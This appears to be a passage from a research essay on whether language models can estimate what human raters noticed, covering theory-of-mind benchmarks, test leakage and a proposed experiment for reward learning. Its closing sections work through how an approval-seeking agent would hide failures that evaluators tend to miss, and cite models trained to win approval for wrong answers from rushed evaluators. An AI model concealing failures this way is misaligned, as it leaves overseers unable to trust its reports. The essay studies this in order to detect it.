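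AutoToM could have another weakness in reward learning. It adds a variable if doing so makes the final answer sufficiently more certain. This works for benchmark questions, which always have a right answer. But if an owner can't see behind the sofa, a learner should stay unsure whether the owner cares about cups, and a method that favors certainty might make the learner overconfident.

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of error because it doesn't measure the model's confidence. Suppose two language models correctly answer that the owner probably missed a breakage, one with a probability of 0.7 and the other with 0.99. A benchmark would mark both as right. A learner then uses these figures for the ten days of broken cups, with nine "good" presses and one "bad", treating each day's view as independent. The probability that the owner cares stays at about 0.50 with the second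 model's figure but drops to 0.17 with the first's.

An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models for probabilities to test for the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let what you know affect your estimate of what someone else believes. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character had reason to look and 0% to the one that held the object. GPT-4o gave the former between 43% and about 77%, depending on the condition. GPT-5 clearly avoided the bias, but 100% leaves no room for an evaluator who unexpectedly noticed something, so the result doesn't show that its probabilities would suit real people.

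### Transparent bags and leaked answers

A model might pass these tests because it recognises a familiar story. In one classic item, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 version in which Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often failed to take this into account. A learner that made the same mistake would wrongly assume that an evaluator had missed something in plain view.

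de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new items based on Ullman's alterations, because models could have seen the published ones in training. They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, coped better with altered stories and different prompts. They attribute this to the models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. A learner would benefit either way. However, the models' interfaces didn't allow a fully controlled comparison.

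Larger models also seem to do better. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which the larger ones were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between leakage from training on many similar tasks and leakage from training on the test items themselves. SimpleToM's stories and answers are public, so a very high score from a later model could reflect either. Outsiders can rarely check, since developers seldom publish their training data. Even a newly written item may not rule out leakage, because, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out, nobody has a clear rule for how different it must be from the old ones.

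### The experiment nobody seems to have run

All these tests are about characters in stories. There doesn't seem to be a published study in which a language model predicts what a human rater noticed or missed, or adjusts real ratings to account for what the rater knew.

Some studies have collected data that would be useful for testing whether language models can infer an evaluator's perspective. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), people rated conversations, then saw the problems GPT-4 had detected and could revise their ratings. The revisions mostly brought them closer to GPT-4's ratings, though some people changed far more than others. They may have realised they had missed something, or just deferred to GPT-4. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found evidence that people who review a set of marked translation errors find some that the first pass missed. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives the same judge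 a piece of work with and without the material it was based on, which isolates the effect of what the judge can see, but the judge is a language model.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a model decide whether a user's complaint pointed to a real fault or a personal preference. A learner also needs to make this distinction, but it doesn't cover what users failed to notice.

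A direct test could go like this:

1. People rate an AI agent's work from its log, with a time limit. The researchers know where the faults are because they planted them.
2. Each person lists the problems they noticed, then sees the full record and rates the work again.
3. A language model gets the log, the full record, the time limit and a description of the rater's expertise. It estimates the probability that the rater noticed each fault.
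4. The researchers fit three reward models to the first ratings. One takes the ratings at face value, one uses the language model's estimates, and one uses the raters' own lists. They compare how well each predicts fully informed ratings of new work.

For step 3, the researchers could average the squared difference between each estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the rater noticed the fault and 0 if not. If raters notice 30% of the faults, answering 0.3 every time gives an average of 0.21. A language model's average has to be below 0.21 to show any ability to predict which faults people miss.

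Step 4 would show whether better estimates would improve the reward model. If the raters' own lists improve it but the language model's estimates don't, the problem is the language model's estimates. If even the lists don't help, the ratings may contain too little information about the hidden faults. Some of the planted faults should be ones that people notice and don't mind. Otherwise a model that discounted every approval would appear to be good at judging what people notice.

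### The same estimate can serve two purposes

Good estimates of what people know would also help a model decide what to tell them, but there is little evidence that models use such estimates well. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models handle a statement in a user's question and concluded that models respond to factual errors "ambiguously and ineffectively". The model doesn't even have to infer the mistaken belief here, because the user has written it down.

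Training can make models adapt to evaluators. In Harris and colleagues' addition task, most of the trained models learned to use a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. But suggestibility is different from knowledge, and no experiment seems to have varied what the evaluator knows while keeping the question the same. Wen and colleagues' models became better at getting rushed evaluators to approve wrong answers, but a model can learn what usually gets approved without representing what any particular person knows.

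*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can use theory of mind more actively, by planning actions that lead someone else to hold a particular belief. Wilf and colleagues had already warned that theory of mind could be used for deceptive political or financial persuasion.

Suppose an agent trained to win approval fails at some tasks. If it reports a failure, the evaluator approves with probability 0.3. If it hides the failure, the evaluator approves with probability 0.1 if they notice it and 0.9 if they don't. The agent knows only that evaluators notice 80% of hidden failures. Hiding a failure wins approval with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the agent does better by reporting every failure.

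Suppose the agent instead has a better model of evaluators, which correctly predicts that they always notice half of the failures and notice the other half only 60% of the time. Hiding a failure of the second kind earns approval with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, so the agent now hides those and reports the rest. A learner that interprets feedback could use the same estimates to give less weight to approval when a failure is easy to miss.

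A theory-of-mind score can't distinguish a model that wants approval from one that wants the evaluator to be informed, since both need to know whether the evaluator is aware of a failure. Researchers could instead compare their behaviour by giving a model a failed task and telling it either that the evaluator will see the full record or that the evaluator will see only the log. When the evaluator will see only the log, a model that wants approval has less reason to mention the failure, while one that wants the evaluator to be informed has more.
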